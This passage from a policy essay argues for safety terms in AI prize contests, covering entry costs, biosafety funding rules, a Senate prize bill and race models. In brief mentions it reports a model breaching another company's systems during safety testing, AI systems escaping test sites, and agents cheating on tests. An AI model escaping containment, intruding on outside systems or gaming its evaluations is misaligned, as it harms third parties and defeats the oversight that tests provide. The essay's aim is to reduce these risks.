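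Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. In August, Meta became the third major AI developer to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). If companies of this size cannot guarantee isolation, a team of graduate students probably can't either, so the sponsor should supply the test site.

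### When each duty should start

Suppose a team has a 10% chance of winning $4 million and expects to spend $300,000 on its entry. Its expected gain is

0.10 × $4,000,000 − $300,000 = $100,000.

A safety duty that costs $150,000 turns this into an expected loss of $50,000, so a team that cares only about money won't enter. It would need at least an 11.25% chance of winning to break even. Outsiders whose chances look poor would be the first to drop out.

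The total cost depends on when the duty starts. Meeting it would cost $6.3 million if it applied to all 42 teams in a semifinal, but $1.05 million if it applied only to the seven finalists. The team in the example would then bear the cost only if it reached the final. If it has a one in two chance of doing so, the duty costs it $75,000 on average and entering is still worth $25,000.

The sponsor could also pay the $1.05 million itself. That is less than 4% of the prize money in the AI Cyber Challenge, and DARPA has paid finalists' costs before. Crawford and Wulkan report that each of the seven finalists in the 2016 contest received $750,000 to build its system. They also warn that a sponsor may get fewer and weaker entrants if the prize money does not reflect the work involved, so a sponsor that adds a duty should usually add money too.

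Containment, a ban on touching outside computers, and incident reporting have to apply from the beginning, because a system can escape on its first test run. Private reporting of real flaws must start early too, since teams may find some before the final, as they did in 2024. A team that leaves after the first round may still know about a dangerous flaw, and it should still have to report it privately. These early duties put little burden on entrants if the sponsor provides the test site and somebody to receive reports. Full evaluations and release plans can wait until the sponsor knows which few systems matter.

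### Research money with conditions in the life sciences

American biologists have worked under funding conditions of this kind for more than a decade. The government adopted a policy on dual-use research in 2012 and has revised or replaced its rules several times since. The newest version is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026.

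It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and that could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review any experiment that might have such results before an agency funds it. The body should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. Researchers whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and tell the agency within 24 hours. The reviewers may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work carries no such risk. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for new life-science money for up to five years.

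A prize sponsor could copy the 24-hour deadline, the audits and the ban on future funding. The review before funding would be harder to copy, because a prize pays for work that teams have already done. The nearest equivalent is a review before the final, when the sponsor still holds most of the money.

The new policy would probably not cover an AI contest. It requires agencies to put its terms into contracts, grants and similar agreements, but does not name prizes. It also does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. A sponsor that wanted these protections in a contest for pathogen-design software would have to write them into its own rules.

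The policy is still coming into force. A 2025 executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new reviews. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to give institutions that guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Some infectious disease experts object that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The government concedes in the policy's first footnote that it would need new legislation to stop such research everywhere, including privately funded work.

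There is very little evidence on whether the earlier reviews made anyone safer. In *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the health department's procedures. It found that the department's agencies can refuse to fund a project if they cannot reduce its risks, but that the department does not always share key information about its reviews with the public. An earlier paper, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, also criticized the lack of systematic data on what such reviews had found or decided.

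Critics think the reviews were weak. Reason (2025), a magazine that generally opposes government regulation, says the department's special panel considered only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The panel may have been too lenient, but scientists may also have dropped their riskiest ideas before it saw them. Outsiders cannot tell without published records. A prize sponsor could avoid this problem by publishing how many entries it reviewed, how many it changed or refused, and why, leaving out dangerous details.

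Some researchers say the rules miss risky work, discourage valuable work and take too long, according to *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed 520 people in the United States, mostly biosafety staff, and found that financial support and the difficulty of applying the policies varied significantly between types of institution. Of the 428 who answered a question about staffing, 87 worked at an institution with one biosafety specialist or none. Most small teams in an AI contest would have no such specialist, so the sponsor should provide the reviewers.

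### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (S. 3809), a bill in Congress, would make AI prizes much larger and more common. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would run contests under the general prize statute in 16 categories, from national security to agriculture. Safety appears in the last category, "cross-cutting challenges in artificial intelligence", along with subjects such as privacy and robustness.

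The bill allows prizes for AI safety but sets no safety conditions for entrants. The NSF could hold a contest for safer AI, but the bill would not require an entrant in the cybersecurity category to contain its system, test it for misuse or report an accident. The NSF's director could add these requirements, because the bill makes the director responsible for the entry rules and the procedures for testing and judging. The director must consult the White House science office about which challenges to choose, but consulting NIST is optional, even though NIST has run a contest with paid attackers.

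Other parts of the bill also fail to address misuse. After each award, the director would have to describe the winning entry and "its benefits to the United States" to Congress, but would not have to report its risks. Federal science agencies would have to identify and publish data sets for grand challenges, but no one would have to check first whether the data could help an attacker. The lack of a check would not matter for most subjects, but it could for data on pathogens.

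Each winner would receive at least $1 million, or at least $10 million in a compulsory contest on cancer. A single winner of a safety prize would get more than NIST awarded to all the winners of its privacy contest combined. But the minimum could make it harder to withhold money from a winner who neglected a later duty, since that winner would still be entitled to $1 million. The director could avoid this problem by withholding only the money above the minimum, or by naming the winners only after they had met their duties.

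Congress could close most of these gaps with short amendments. It could require the director to assess each challenge's potential for misuse before opening it, publish the safety terms, screen the data sets and include risks in the reports. These changes would barely affect low-risk contests.

The bill may not get that far. Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced it on February 9, 2026. PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking page, lists it in the Senate Commerce Committee with no further activity. A 2024 version failed to advance in either chamber, according to FedScoop. The current bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

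### Small purses and other kinds of leverage

A department could put continuing safety duties in the contracts it gives prize winners, since a sponsor often has more to offer than the prize money. After ForAllSecure won the Cyber Grand Challenge, the Defense Department gave it an $8 million contract to develop its system further, then $45 million to deploy it, according to Crawford and Wulkan. Contracts like these are worth far more than the prize, which helps answer the objection that federal prizes, at about 0.02% of federal research spending, seem too small to change anyone's behaviour.

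Access to resources can work as well as prize money. The Air Force Research Laboratory once held a contest for better specialised chips that had no cash prize but offered selected entrants design tools, which it valued at $10 million per licence. The sponsor of an AI challenge could offer computing time, realistic test data or a secure place to run experiments, and withdraw access from a team that broke the rules.

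Safety conditions give a sponsor little influence over the largest AI companies, which have their own computers and customers. The conditions will mainly affect smaller teams and military suppliers. That is a good reason to choose terms that reduce the danger from those groups' systems, and not to expect the terms to control the whole industry.

### Rivals that ignore the rules

Rival companies and states outside a contest don't have to follow its rules, so a careful entrant may lose ground to a less careful rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind of pressure, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds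 with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team does win, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

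se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

In a model of n teams racing to build AI, e is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much capability matters to winning compared with skimping on safety. The teams choose complete safety if μ is at least e times n. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%, and halving the enmity between them lowers it to 60%.

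Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information adds to the danger. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if both learn each other's.

A contest can make this kind of race worse by attracting more teams and publishing a leaderboard. But its sponsor can refuse to rank any entry that fails a safety test, so that cutting safety below the passing level no longer helps a team win. Armstrong and colleagues similarly advise steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

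An experiment supports the concern about leaderboards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people raced by repeatedly choosing safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one but raised the chance of a setback at the end. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Players took no fewer risks at 90% than at 60%. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

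The researchers had not planned the analyses of opponents' moves and race position, and people playing a game may behave differently from AI companies. Still, the results suggest that a sponsor might reduce risk-taking more by hiding the standings between rounds than by increasing the penalties.

Outside the contest, the objection is largely right. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for commercial leadership, the "prize" in its title. The main scenario assumes, for illustration, a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three go at full speed. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for the three together, its rivals slow down only a little and the chance falls to 57%. If a common rule binds all three, the chance falls to about 6%. One company slowing down alone therefore achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule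 does.

A contest rule that binds only entrants would do no better than that company, so a sponsor should not present it as a way to slow the global race. An open-source prize would not slow the race either, because it makes only the entrants publish. In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to a common pace because none could get ahead.

Most of the terms in the graded design work regardless of what rivals do. A maintainer who receives a private report can fix the flaw even if a foreign contest doesn't require private reporting, and a sealed test site still protects the people outside it. The objection is strongest against a long delay before release, because a rival may publish a similar tool in the meantime. A sponsor could end the delay early once an equally good tool is public.

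### Whether general law would do better

A law can bind developers who never enter a contest, and it still applies after the prize money is gone. Where a good law exists, a prize condition that repeats it adds little. Cotra told Axios that solving the problem of agents cheating on tests will take rules "enforced uniformly and fairly", and no single sponsor can provide those.

At the federal level, the United States relies heavily on voluntary promises. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies agreed to voluntary safety controls and independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Gan notes that the pact sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, even if every company raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would use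 some of the added safety to go faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

A sponsor can put a safety term in its next rulebook without waiting for Congress. It also controls details that a general law could hardly cover, such as how many points a patch earns or when seven particular systems become public. Every entrant can read a contest's rules before deciding whether to take part. Nolan reports that smaller AI companies have complained about the government's unpublished rules for advanced models, which critics fear could quietly give some companies a head start.

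Lawmakers can also use contests to try out a safety test on a few systems before requiring it by law for everyone. If paid attackers can defeat the test in two weeks, it isn't ready to become a legal standard.

### Paying for defence first

A sponsor worried about speeding up AI can change what it pays for as well as how it pays. If defences arrive before the attacks they are meant to stop, people are safer even if nobody, rivals included, slows down. This approach, often called differential technology development, also suits small prizes, which have more effect where private markets pay little. Crawford and Wulkan recommended in 2021 that federal agencies consider more contests on AI safety and security, on trust and explainability, and on AI for cybersecurity.

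A defensive label can hide an offensive tool, as it partly did in the AI Cyber Challenge. Sponsors should therefore focus on the defensive work that is least useful to attackers. In software security, this includes checking that a patch does not break anything, filtering out false reports and installing updates on old hospital equipment. Defenders also need more help with this work than with finding flaws. For encryption, a contest could reward tools that find and replace outdated methods in a company's systems.

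Such work is harder to score in a weekend final because its value appears only when people use the results. Holding back part of the prize therefore makes most sense here. The sponsor could pay a modest sum for a working tool and more as hospitals or utilities install the fixes it produces.

Armed forces will still want to fund weapons, and a contest for defensive tools alone would not meet that need. But they can put safety tests first. In its drone swarm contest, the Pentagon could use an early phase to test whether a swarm stops on command and behaves predictably after losing its radio link. Only the teams that pass would go on to work with targets.
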